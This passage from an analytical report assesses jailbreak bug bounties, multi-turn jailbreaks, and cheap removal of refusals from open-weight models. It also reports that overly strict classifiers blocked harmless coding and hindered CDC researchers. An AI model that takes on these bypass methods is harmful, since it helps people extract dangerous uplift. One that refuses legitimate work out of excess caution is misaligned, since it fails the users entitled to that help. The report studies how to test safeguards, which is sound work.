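Cunningham and colleagues don't name the experts or say how many hours they worked, so readers can't compare their rate of discovery with the participants'. They thank the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the research nonprofit FAR.AI for attacking "various versions" of the system, but these may or may not be the unnamed experts. It is unclear whether any outside expert attacked the newest system, for which the bounty produced one high-risk find and no universal jailbreak.

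Participants had found universal jailbreaks for two of Anthropic's other systems, so the bounties succeeded on two of the three systems in the paper that somebody is known to have broken. If a bounty has a two in three chance of finding a universal jailbreak that experts could find, and 50 of 100 new systems have one, the bounties would miss it in about 17 of those 50 and find nothing in the other 50. Experts could then break 17 of the 67 systems with null results, or 25 percent. If 90 of the 100 systems had such a jailbreak, experts could break 30 of the 40 systems with null results, or 75 percent.

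The starting figure of 90 percent is closer to the record, because the UK institute has found some way around every system it has tested. Two in three is also probably generous, since it leaves out any system that experts could break but haven't. Three systems are too few to establish a rate, but they show that a null result shouldn't convince anyone that no universal jailbreak exists. A null result is still decent evidence that people without the experts' tools will struggle to find one.

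### How long experts take

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. Over several generations of models, the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours, according to Computer Weekly. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk hosted by FAR.AI, Xander Davies of the institute said his team took about 30 minutes to jailbreak the latest models at the time from some providers and about five hours for those from others.

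Participants who found universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's bounties reported spending an average of 27 hours on the four found in one system and 100 hours on the only one found in another. Those times leave out everyone who failed. The institute's testers are faster partly because they are professionals and can reuse tools and attacks from earlier tests. The comparison is rough, since they also attack models from companies with weaker safeguards than Anthropic's. Still, the rise in the institute's times and the gap between providers are useful evidence, because one team measured both with similar methods.

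These times also suggest that an unclaimed reward can overstate what a jailbreak costs. An expert who charges $200 an hour and needs five hours to break a model has spent $1,000 worth of time. If that model also had an unclaimed $25,000 prize, the prize would be 25 times that cost. It would most likely be unclaimed because the people able to win it hadn't entered.

Davies gave two reasons why a model can look strong in a developer's documents and then fail in public. Models answer some harmful requests much more readily than others, so the result depends on which ones the developer tested. Safeguards also perform differently depending on how users reach the model. Both problems affect bounties, because they test a short list of questions and sometimes only one app.

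### What 1,000 hours on Claude Fable 5 covered

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners, mostly to defend software against attack. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with extra safeguards, mainly against hacking, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

In its launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that an external bug bounty had "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". According to its *System Card* (2026) for the two models, Anthropic ran the bounty with Gray Swan and used hacking tasks rather than weapons questions. Most of the effort went into a public contest on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, not Fable 5. Anthropic had fitted the older model with the same classifier and a similar probe.

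The number of hours is also an estimate. Anthropic counted about 100,000 attempts and judged that they corresponded to "on the order of 1,000 hours", or about 36 seconds per attempt. Participants in the earlier test of Anthropic's newest weapons classifiers sent queries at about the same pace. But the hacking tasks ranged from a few steps to extended sessions, so the true total could be well above or below 1,000 hours. If it was 1,000, finding no universal jailbreaks puts the upper bound on their rate at about one per 330 hours, much looser than the bound from the 2024 bounty.

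A private contest to jailbreak Fable 5 itself received 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded. Because the contest was so hard, Anthropic continued it as hourly paid work to keep people engaged. This supports the earlier point about prizes, since people who expect to fail have little reason to compete for one.

Anthropic acknowledges weaknesses in both contests. Participants had no API access to the models, which ruled out heavy automation. They also couldn't rewind a conversation after a block, so they lost their progress. In the private contest, vetting and a short duration limited the number of attempts.

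Other organizations tested the same safeguards with different access, and some got further.

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public contest | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each for one task |
| Private contest | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5, launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | A jailbreak for single questions, later some multi-step attacks |
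| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting an earlier attack, about five more on an automated method | One browser exploit and several simpler tasks, nothing universal |
| 10a Labs | The classifiers, on one ransomware task | About 20 hours | None |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5, launch safeguards | 30 public jailbreak techniques | None |

In the unnamed partner's tests, Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single questions, with or without the public techniques. The UK institute took a few hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. Public techniques are thus a poor substitute for an expert who designs an attack for one system, probably because developers train their classifiers on those techniques.

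The institute then extended its attack to tasks that take the model many steps. After about two more days, the jailbreak sometimes got the model to carry out several malicious steps but could not reliably get it to complete a long task. The institute called these results interim and warned against using the time its attack took to compare Fable 5 with other models, because it had spent part of that time adapting its methods to long tasks.

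Anthropic also built an automated attacker from a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.7. It had up to 400 turns and, unlike the bounty participants, could rewind after a block. It completed 73 percent of a set of short hacking tasks on Opus 4.7 and 57 percent on Opus 4.8, each with its normal safeguards, but only 5 percent on Fable 5. The new safeguards were clearly harder to beat, even for an attacker that could rewind.

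Anthropic expected the classifiers to "hold up for several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", and the tests before launch are consistent with that. But some experts will eventually break a safeguard meant to last several days, so Anthropic was also relying on its ability to notice a break and respond quickly.

### The June 2026 suspension

Within days of the launch, the pseudonymous jailbreaker Pliny posted what he presented as a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. Anthropic examined the examples and rejected the claim. Eduard Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that the company said some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic added that a wider review of recent usage had found no sign that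 anyone had got dangerous content past the safeguards.

It is plausible that some of the answers came from another model, because a tester who misses the notice that Opus 4.8 has taken over may attribute the older model's answers to Fable 5. It is harder for an outsider to check whether the remaining answers were harmless, since Anthropic was judging a claim against its own product. Publishing the full answers would settle the question, but it would also spread harmful material if the claim were true.

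A separate finding by researchers at Amazon led to the suspension. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After the US government learned of their report, it imposed export controls on both models on 12 June. The order required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to VPNCentral, Anthropic complained at the time that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak.

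Anthropic then reviewed the report with Amazon and the government. Anthropic said weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

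The repair made the model less useful to ordinary programmers because the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that users had already complained that the first version was too restrictive. A bounty wouldn't reveal these mistaken blocks, since it pays people only for getting past the safeguards.

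### What the case does to the bounty evidence

Nobody showed that Pliny's or Amazon's method was a universal jailbreak for either weapons questions or hacking. On 30 June Anthropic wrote that it still knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. The bounty's main result therefore still held after three weeks of attention from the public, a government and a large technology company, though the model was offline for part of that time.

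The comparison with weaker models is also a good argument that Amazon's finding added little to residual risk. If an attacker could have got the same help from another available model, the bypass provides almost no uplift, however easy it is. For the same reason, Anthropic had decided that Fable 5's classifiers needn't block every search for vulnerabilities. The classifiers are meant to stop the model from writing exploits and from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find.

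But Anthropic carried out the comparison itself, while the return of its most capable public model depended on the outcome. In its account, Anthropic doesn't say how much it told the weaker models. Finding a flaw in a few lines of code already flagged as suspicious is much easier than finding it in a large program. If the weaker models got hints like that, their success doesn't show that an attacker could have used them instead of Fable 5. Anthropic adds that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That supports Anthropic's view that the safeguards are hard to beat, but doesn't show whether the weaker models got hints.

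The bounty's scope is a more serious problem. Its tasks covered exploiting vulnerabilities, writing ransomware and worms, and breaking into a target system. The categories Anthropic listed didn't include searching code for vulnerabilities, which made up most of Amazon's report. Participants could have failed at every task for another 10,000 hours without revealing that the model would search for vulnerabilities if given the right prompt.

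Two other results in the system card came closer to predicting what happened than the absence of universal jailbreaks did. The UK institute's jailbreak for single questions covered vulnerability discovery, a result Anthropic published on launch day. The two successful jailbreaks in the public contest were also narrow, and both worked on the simpler tasks that have both legitimate and harmful uses.

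Narrow jailbreaks may also matter more in hacking than in biology, where a novice needs help with a long chain of steps. In hacking, one serious flaw in widely used software can be enough to cause damage, and a skilled attacker may need help only with finding it. A bounty designed around universal jailbreaks therefore suits biology better, even though the Fable 5 contests used that design for hacking.

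The case provides almost no evidence about weapons questions. At launch, Fable 5 passed most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, so a jailbreaker could get little from Fable 5 on those subjects without first defeating a very broad filter. Anthropic narrowed that filter in August. It has since released Claude Fable 5.2, and the tests from June don't show how the new model's safeguards compare.

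### Jailbreaks that take five messages

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that researchers at the network equipment company Cisco had got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini within five turns of conversation. According to Digital Trends' summary, *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, they gradually steered each conversation around the restrictions until the chatbot gave potentially dangerous answers about biological weapons. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's AI threat research, told the Journal that developers can't fully secure any model against someone who keeps trying.

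If the answers were as detailed as a bounty requires, Cisco's results would be much worse news for the developers than anything in the Fable 5 case. The public account doesn't establish whether they were. It omits the model versions, number of attempts and scoring standard, and "potentially dangerous" could describe anything from a textbook fact to a missing step in a weapons project. Bounty graders in 2024 compared each answer with a helpful-only model's, but the account doesn't indicate that Cisco did.

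Cisco published a study of long conversations in May, and some coverage has confused it with the July report. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, put a success rate of 88 percent in the headline of a story about the five-turn test. That figure matches the highest result in the May study, which came from xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. That model wasn't one of the three chatbots in the July report.

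In *Proprietary Problems* (May 2026), Conley and Chang tested 15 models from five companies with about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 attacks spread over more than 1,400 conversations. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that the attack success rate against Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18 percent with single prompts to 73 percent in conversations. It rose from a few percent to nearly 25 percent against GPT-5.4, and from a few percent to between 11 and 16 percent against the Claude models.

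Conversations worked less well than single prompts against the three versions of Amazon's Nova, and one version had the lowest conversational attack success rate of all the models, about 8 percent. The small differences among the lowest rates may be due to chance. If Cisco divided the conversations evenly, each model had about 95, which gives a measured rate of 13 percent a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The gap between Grok and Claude is far too large to be explained by chance.

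Turning on Grok's reasoning mode cut its conversational rate roughly in half. The weights presumably stayed the same, so a bounty that tested only one mode could be badly misleading about the other. Davies raised the same problem about how users reach a model.

OpenAI's bounties require a winning jailbreak to be a single prompt in a new conversation, so its program could end with no winner even while Cisco's method worked on the same model. Anthropic's 2024 bounty accepted gradual attacks, so a null result under its rules is better evidence that such attacks fail. According to Digital Trends, OpenAI's internal tests had already shown by 2024 that extended questioning could persuade ChatGPT to give increasingly dangerous biological guidance.

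An attack that takes five messages for every question is still less useful than a true universal jailbreak. In the first section's invented example, a person needed 20 answers and each message carried a 2 percent chance of losing the account. Someone who needs five messages per answer sends 100 messages and has about a 13 percent chance of getting all 20 answers without losing the account, compared with 67 percent for someone with a universal jailbreak. Monitoring matters much more against this kind of attacker, and a bounty that tests only the classifiers would leave out most of that protection.

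### Answers that need no jailbreak

The Journal also reported that hundreds of ordinary users began asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after OpenAI upgraded the model in the summer of 2025. Experts in biology and terrorism later examined some of the conversations and reportedly judged some of the information dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned accounts involved in such conversations.

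This is one of the few public figures relevant to N, the number of people who try to get harmful help, but it is a poor measure of N. Many of the users were probably curious, frightened or writing fiction. The figure also covers only one company's product, and presumably only the conversations that its systems or staff noticed.

The accurate answers are more troubling for the bounty evidence. It isn't clear from the public account how the users got them. Some may have used jailbreaks, but others may have asked questions that the safeguards allowed. A bounty can't detect the second kind of answer, because the developer picks test questions that the model is supposed to refuse.

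Developers allow some risky questions on purpose. OpenAI's executives have been reluctant to make the model refuse many biology questions, because public-health workers and drug researchers depend on the answers. Anthropic set stricter limits, and Claude's restrictions reportedly hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. If a company relaxes its limits to help such researchers, everyone else can get the same answers without a jailbreak, and the results of its next bounty may not change.

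## Whether bounty findings apply to weights released without safeguards

A developer can tighten the limits on a model it hosts, but not on one whose weights it has published. Publishing the weights also removes most of the safeguards that a bounty tests, so results from the hosted model may not hold for the downloaded one. Whether they do depends partly on whether the bounty found a jailbreak or ended with a null result.

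### What release takes away

| Safeguard | On a hosted model | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Screen requests and answers | Users can run the model without them |
| Monitoring | Shows the developer patterns of misuse | The developer sees nothing |
| Account checks and bans | Let the developer shut people out | There is no account to close |
| Fixes | Reach every user at once | Reach only people who install them |
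| Refusal training | Part of the weights | Stays, but fine-tuning can remove it |
| Filtering of training data | Part of the weights | Stays until someone trains the missing knowledge back in |

A developer can publish a classifier alongside the weights, and an honest company that hosts the model for customers may use it, but a person who wants harmful answers can run the model without it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats content filters on open models as trivial to disable. Legitimate users also benefit from being able to run models without these filters. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, used open models to investigate a 2026 attack on its servers because Claude's safeguards had mistaken its analysis for an attack.

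CBS News also points out that Anthropic could discover the possible bioweapons work described in its September 2026 report partly because Claude runs on Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic banned the accounts, reported them and used the findings to improve its safeguards. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the developer of an open-weight model can't observe how people use it or trace misuse to its source. Some of them work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open models and so has an interest in releasing weights.

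A developer that releases a model's weights also loses much of its ability to fix flaws. In June 2026 Anthropic trained a new classifier against Amazon's technique and applied it to every Fable 5 user. Tse and colleagues note that a fix to an open model works only if the people running it choose to adopt it, and anyone who wants to use the flaw will keep the old copy.

In the equation from the first section, releasing weights without safeguards moves s toward 1 and lowers c. With that section's invented figures, raising s from 0.01 to 1 would increase extra attacks from one every twenty years to five a year. This is the extreme case, since it assumes that everyone who tries gets a copy without refusals and manages to run it.

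### Where Anthropic's protection sat

The rerun of prompts from Anthropic's 2024 bounty, described earlier, is a rare measurement of how much each layer contributes. Sharma and colleagues separately tested newer classifiers with automated jailbreak attempts on chemical weapons questions.

| Version of the system | Success, bounty prompts | Success, automated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | 16% | About 100%, by selection |
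| With refusal training | 14% | 86% |
| With refusal training and an input classifier | 2% | – |
| With refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% | Under 5% |

In the bounty sample, refusal training stopped one in eight of the prompts that worked on the helpful-only model, and the two classifiers then blocked all but one in 28 of the rest. For the automated test, Sharma and colleagues kept only the attempts that worked on a helpful-only model, and refusal training stopped about one in seven of them. Most of the measured protection therefore came from outside the weights and would be lost if the weights were released.

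The 16 percent is low for a model with no refusal training, probably because participants had altered their questions to get past the classifiers. The grader still marked the answers against the original questions.

The drop from 14 to 0.5 percent therefore understates the classifiers' effect, because they also pushed participants into asking worse questions. A person with a downloaded model and no classifier can ask questions without disguising them, and if the model no longer refuses, most answers will be about as good as those used to write the rubric. The relevant success rate for released weights is thus much closer to 100 percent than to 16.

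Bounty submissions understate the effect of refusal training in one respect, because they come only from people trying to get around safeguards, and refusal training works better against people who simply ask. Once the weights are released, this holds only for users who run them unmodified.

### What it costs to remove refusals

Removing safeguards was already inexpensive for early open models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites work by Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. Newer methods edit the weights directly and need less skill. In The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), Financial Times reporters describe removing the refusals from Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes with a free tool and no specialist hardware. The tool's creator said he had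 done the same to Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. By contrast, Anthropic expected its classifiers for Fable 5 to hold for several days against top experts.

Most people don't need to remove a model's refusals themselves, because someone else has already done it. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) counts more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face whose refusals have been removed this way, up from about 600 in 2024. The tool's creator says models made with it have been downloaded 13 million times. Downloads are a poor measure of misuse, since one person can download many models and most users presumably want fiction, privacy or fewer pointless refusals. But they show that a novice can skip the step that a jailbreak bounty measures.

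Many open models also refuse less to begin with. *BioTIER* (2026) tests whether models refuse risky biology requests, and no open model came near the best hosted ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored highest among the open models at 47.1 percent, Z.AI's GLM 5.2 scored 33.4 percent, and DeepSeek V3.1 scored lowest of all the models at 5.6 percent. Part of the gap comes from safeguards outside the weights. For example, API-level refusals for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0 to almost 100 percent.

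*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues against restricting open weights on the ground that companies also sell fine-tuning of their hosted models. It cites Qi and colleagues, who in 2024 compromised the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples for less than $0.20. Bounties for hosted models have so far tested chat or coding products, and this result is a good reason to include fine-tuning services too. It is weaker evidence that open and hosted releases are equally risky, because a company hosting a model can still screen the training data, run classifiers on the tuned model and withdraw the service.

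### Why a success transfers and a null result doesn't

Suppose two models are protected by the same excellent classifiers, but one contains a great deal of virology knowledge and the other almost none. Bounty programs for both could find no jailbreaks. The difference in knowledge would matter only if the developers then released the weights without the classifiers.

A null result could in principle be weak evidence that a model lacks dangerous knowledge, because participants who got past such a model's safeguards would have nothing useful to report. In an invented example, an observer thinks it equally likely that a model has dangerous knowledge or lacks it. If the model has the knowledge, participants have a 10 percent chance of extracting a winning answer. If it lacks the knowledge, there is still a 1 percent chance that the grader accepts a worthless answer. A null result then lowers the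 probability that the model has the knowledge from 50 to 48 percent, while a success raises it to 91 percent.

Under Anthropic's scoring, a bounty in which nobody succeeds isn't even weak evidence that the model lacks dangerous knowledge. The pass mark is based on the model's own unrestricted (helpful-only) answers, so a model that knows less has a lower pass mark. An expert could tell from those answers what the weights contain, but the developer has them before the bounty begins.

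How much a success shows depends on how reliable the grader is. If the grader accepted worthless answers 5 percent of the time, the probability after a success would be 67 percent instead of 91. This is a real concern because most of the best reports in 2024 exploited the rubric. Readers should therefore want an expert's judgment of the winning answer before treating it as evidence about the weights.

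A sound answer obtained through a jailbreak sets a lower bound on what the model can do. The model can probably do more than the answer shows, because jailbreaks often reduce accuracy, while fine-tuning can remove refusals with little loss of accuracy. If the hosted model had web access, some of the answer may have come from a search, though someone who downloads the weights can also connect the model to the web.

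A successful jailbreak also doesn't show that releasing a model's weights would add to the risk, because an existing open model may provide the same information. But a jailbreak of one model can be relevant to the release of another. According to The Irish Times, open models have historically narrowed the gap with the leading hosted models within six to 12 months. A valid jailbreak of a hosted model in 2026 is therefore an early indication of what people may be able to download in 2027, without a classifier to block misuse.

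### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Tests of an open model's abilities are useful even if bad actors strip out its safety features, because the stripped version keeps the model's knowledge. A developer can remove the safety features before testing to measure what the model can still do. Tech Policy Press describes a common argument that testing open models is pointless because bad actors will use a stripped version, but this is true only of tests of refusals.

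Before publishing gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, OpenAI examined whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to "High" capability, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It also examined whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025).

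In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, specialist data and a seven-figure computing budget but could not have built a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0 percent, and its scores on general benchmarks stayed about the same. They then trained it on biology tasks with a web browser. Some of these tasks involved finding errors that o3, another OpenAI model, had inserted into laboratory protocols.

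The tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and lower on the other internal biology tests. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High. On four tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, the tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than the Chinese open model DeepSeek R1 with browsing. It still fell short of human experts at debugging protocols. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser, both of which a much poorer attacker could also do.

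The training made little difference to hacking performance. The released model already complied with every request in the hacking tests, and it failed mostly because it managed its time and used tools poorly. Neither the tuned models nor o3 solved any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

This fine-tuning study is far better evidence about a weight release than any bounty so far. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open models, which makes gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was. That bias works against OpenAI's conclusion that the release added little, so the conclusion is more believable. The estimate of the most an attacker could achieve is less secure, because the training data were small and the tools simple. An attacker with better data might get further. OpenAI was also judging its own release, and its threshold for High capability was close. It treated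 ChatGPT agent, released about three months after o3, as High in biology.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge another problem with comparing each release only with existing open models. If every developer may add two points to the best open score, five releases can add ten points without any single release looking like a large step.

### The public contest on gpt-oss-20b

On the day of the release, OpenAI also opened a contest with $500,000 in prizes on Kaggle, a data science competition platform, Infosecurity Magazine reported. Participants looked for new flaws in gpt-oss-20b, which runs on an ordinary laptop with 16 GB of memory. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports over 600 teams and over 5,900 participants. Most of those participants probably never submitted anything, unless teams averaged nearly ten people.

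The contest could not have informed the decision to publish the weights, because they were already public. *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* (Weedon, 2025) notes that OpenAI asked for "novel" vulnerabilities. Novelty makes sense for research, but a malicious user needs only one method that works, and can use an old one such as fine-tuning. Anyone who has the weights can remove gpt-oss-20b's refusals, so a new prompt that gets around them gives that person nothing more.

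The entries were more useful for other models. Nils Durner, a participant, describes a project that made the model treat user text as its own reasoning about policy. The entrants could look inside the model to confirm the explanation, and the attack also worked on o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that malicious people can likewise use open models to look for weaknesses in similar closed models, where the developer's monitoring would make the search harder.

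A jailbreak of a hosted model is evidence of the knowledge that similar weights contain. Jailbreaks of open models also provide evidence of how similar hosted models can fail. Participants could publish their work on gpt-oss-20b, so other developers could learn from it. The non-disclosure agreements in the private bounties prevent this.

### Removing the knowledge from the training data

Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data so that a model never learns it and can't reveal it. This safeguard remains after the weights are released because it shapes the weights themselves. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, tested it on language models, using questions as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats. Filtered models did no better than chance on fill-in-the-blank questions and kept their general knowledge.

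The filtering was also harder to undo than refusal training. Restoring the missing ability in a model with 6.9 billion parameters took up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text. But Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such run takes about ten hours on one high-end processor and costs only $50. If the cost rose in proportion to the number of parameters, undoing the filter on a trillion-parameter model would cost about $7,000, a seventh of OpenAI's top bounty prize.

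That extrapolation may be much too low. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, trained protein models of five sizes with and without viral proteins. These models learn from protein sequences instead of text, and biologists use them to predict how mutations change a protein. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse on those proteins but barely changed their other performance. Further training on the omitted proteins restored the lost performance. This cost between $47 and $79 for the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters. The computing needed rose faster than model size between 150 million and 3 billion parameters.

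Data may be harder to get. The estimate for language models assumes that the attacker already has a suitable collection of text, which Maiwald and colleagues say may not always be true. Public databases supply the data for viral proteins, but for practical weapons knowledge the attacker would need to find and recognize good material, which a novice lacks the skill to do.

Mild filtering of training data may have no measurable effect. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data, but the model did as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which was trained on the full amount. The AI Security Institute notes in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a justification for releasing weights. This justification is credible only if the developer has measured the loss of capability and tried to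 reverse it.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Other defenses leave the knowledge in place and are meant to make refusals hard to remove. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models, including five versions of Llama 3 with such defenses, against nine kinds of tampering. It tried 40 settings for each pair of model and attack, because a defense can look strong against a badly configured attack. For each pair, it kept the most harmful version whose score on a general knowledge test had dropped by no more than 10 percent.

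Every model could be made to comply with harmful requests. The worst result for each was above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how fully and convincingly a model complies. The scale doesn't check whether the answers are right, a weakness it shares with the rubric in the 2024 bounty. The 10 percent limit partly makes up for this by excluding models that comply with everything but have lost their abilities.

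The results also bear on who should test a defense, since defenses last longest when tested by the people who built them. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that researchers proposing defenses often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, while the best defense in independent tests lasted several hundred. Similarly, outside experts broke Anthropic's two-stage classifiers after the bounty had failed to.

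### Open models in 2026

OpenAI's test covered a model from August 2025, and open models have improved since. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the research organization's work on AI and biotechnology, says her team found several open models "quite comparable" to frontier models in capability, and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". She adds that information is one small step toward an attack, since a person must still obtain materials and build, test and release the biological agent.

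Researchers from several institutions, including the Anthropic Fellows Program, studied Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, they found it about as capable as GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions with both peaceful and harmful uses, but it refused far fewer requests about weapons. They then removed most of the remaining refusals with under $500 of computing. *Automated draft from LLL*, a machine-written summary of the same study, reports that the refusal rate fell from 100 to 5 percent after about ten hours of work, with core abilities intact. This secondhand figure needs checking, but it agrees with what others found.

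Outside evaluators tested Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, before the company published its weights in the summer of 2026. Forkast reports that the model reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated network attack on average, compared with 28.5 for American frontier models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards didn't block the attempts, so a bounty on Moonshot's hosted version would have had little to test.

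The size of the largest open models still gives some protection. Tse and colleagues point out that running and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the risk lies mainly with well-resourced attackers. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes. Just holding them in memory would take 18 processors with 80 GB each, which would cost $72 an hour at the $4 an hour per processor that Maiwald and colleagues assume. An afternoon of questions would cost under $300, so the expertise is a bigger obstacle than the rent. A cloud company might also notice what a customer is doing, though it usually has less reason to check than the developer of a hosted model.

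Few developers run tests that would measure these risks. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one followed all four evaluation practices the paper proposes, and most followed none.

### A bounty that would inform a release

A bounty could supply some of the missing evidence, but it would have to run before release, on weights close to the final version and without classifiers. Participants would be free to fine-tune the model, connect it to tools and use any data they liked. The developer could run the training jobs on its own servers to keep the weights from leaking. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends staged deployment, in which a developer offers partial access and watches what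 happens before a full release. The bounty could run during one of those stages.

Participants would need different skills from those in the existing programs, because knowing which data to train on would matter far more than writing clever prompts. The developer would have to vet people, as biology bounties do now, and would want teams that combine biologists with machine-learning engineers.

The prize would go to the team that gets the most out of the model compared with what is already available. If S is a team's score on a set of test questions, the gain from the release is

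g = S(new model, tuned) − S(best existing open model, tuned)

A fair comparison requires tuning both the new model and the best existing one. Suppose tuning raises the new model's score from 40 to 55 and the existing model's from 45 to 53. The tuned new model scores 10 points higher than the untuned existing model but only 2 points higher than the tuned one. Participants will neglect the existing model if the bounty pays only for work on the new one, so the developer should reward improvements to either.

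The questions could be harmless but test the same skills. Wallace and colleagues used 52 laboratory protocols that experts had written down from their own work and were not available online, and asked what had gone wrong. Such questions have known answers, so a model gets no credit for padding. But they measure uplift only indirectly. A direct measurement would compare novices using the tuned model with novices using an existing one, and Guerra says testing the whole path to an attack is very hard.

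Each team's computing budget would determine which attackers a result applies to. A tier with $500 per team would represent hobbyists, and one with $1 million per team would represent rich organizations. If 20 capable teams spent their budgets and none raised g above a limit set in advance, the developer would have evidence that people with similar skills and money won't either. The developer should also set an absolute limit on the tuned score, so that a series of small gains can't pass unnoticed.

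### Hazards, costs and the lack of a recall

The most serious objection to a fine-tuning bounty is that a successful entry would itself be dangerous. An ordinary bounty produces prompts that the developer can block, but this one would produce a tuned model and, worse, the dataset used to tune it. A good dataset is small, easy to copy and likely to work on open models that are already public. OpenAI kept its tuned gpt-oss weights private and published only a general account of the method, whereas a bounty would spread knowledge of such methods among dozens of outsiders. Running everything on the developer's servers and using harmless questions would reduce the danger, but participants would still remember what had worked.

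Cost is less of an obstacle than it seems. Giving ten teams a million dollars of computing each would cost $10 million, 200 times OpenAI's top jailbreak prize, but giving twenty teams $500 each would cost $10,000. The cheaper program would probably reveal much of what the expensive one would, since most of OpenAI's gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding a browser. It would miss attackers with excellent private data, whom a developer should worry about most if its model is already strong.

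Developers can't recall published weights, and no bounty design can make up for that. If a bounty on a hosted model misses a jailbreak, the developer can still fix the flaw when somebody finds it. Published weights remain available to anyone who later invents a method the bounty missed, with the tools and data of 2028 or 2030. A null result from a bounty on open weights is therefore evidence only about the techniques available at the time, which is why Tse and colleagues want developers of open models to set their thresholds more conservatively than developers of hosted ones.

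## How bounty results enter release decisions

Developers already cite bounty results to argue that a hosted model is safe enough to release. The fullest public example is Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which describes the protections the company introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

### Anthropic's case for its level 3 safeguards

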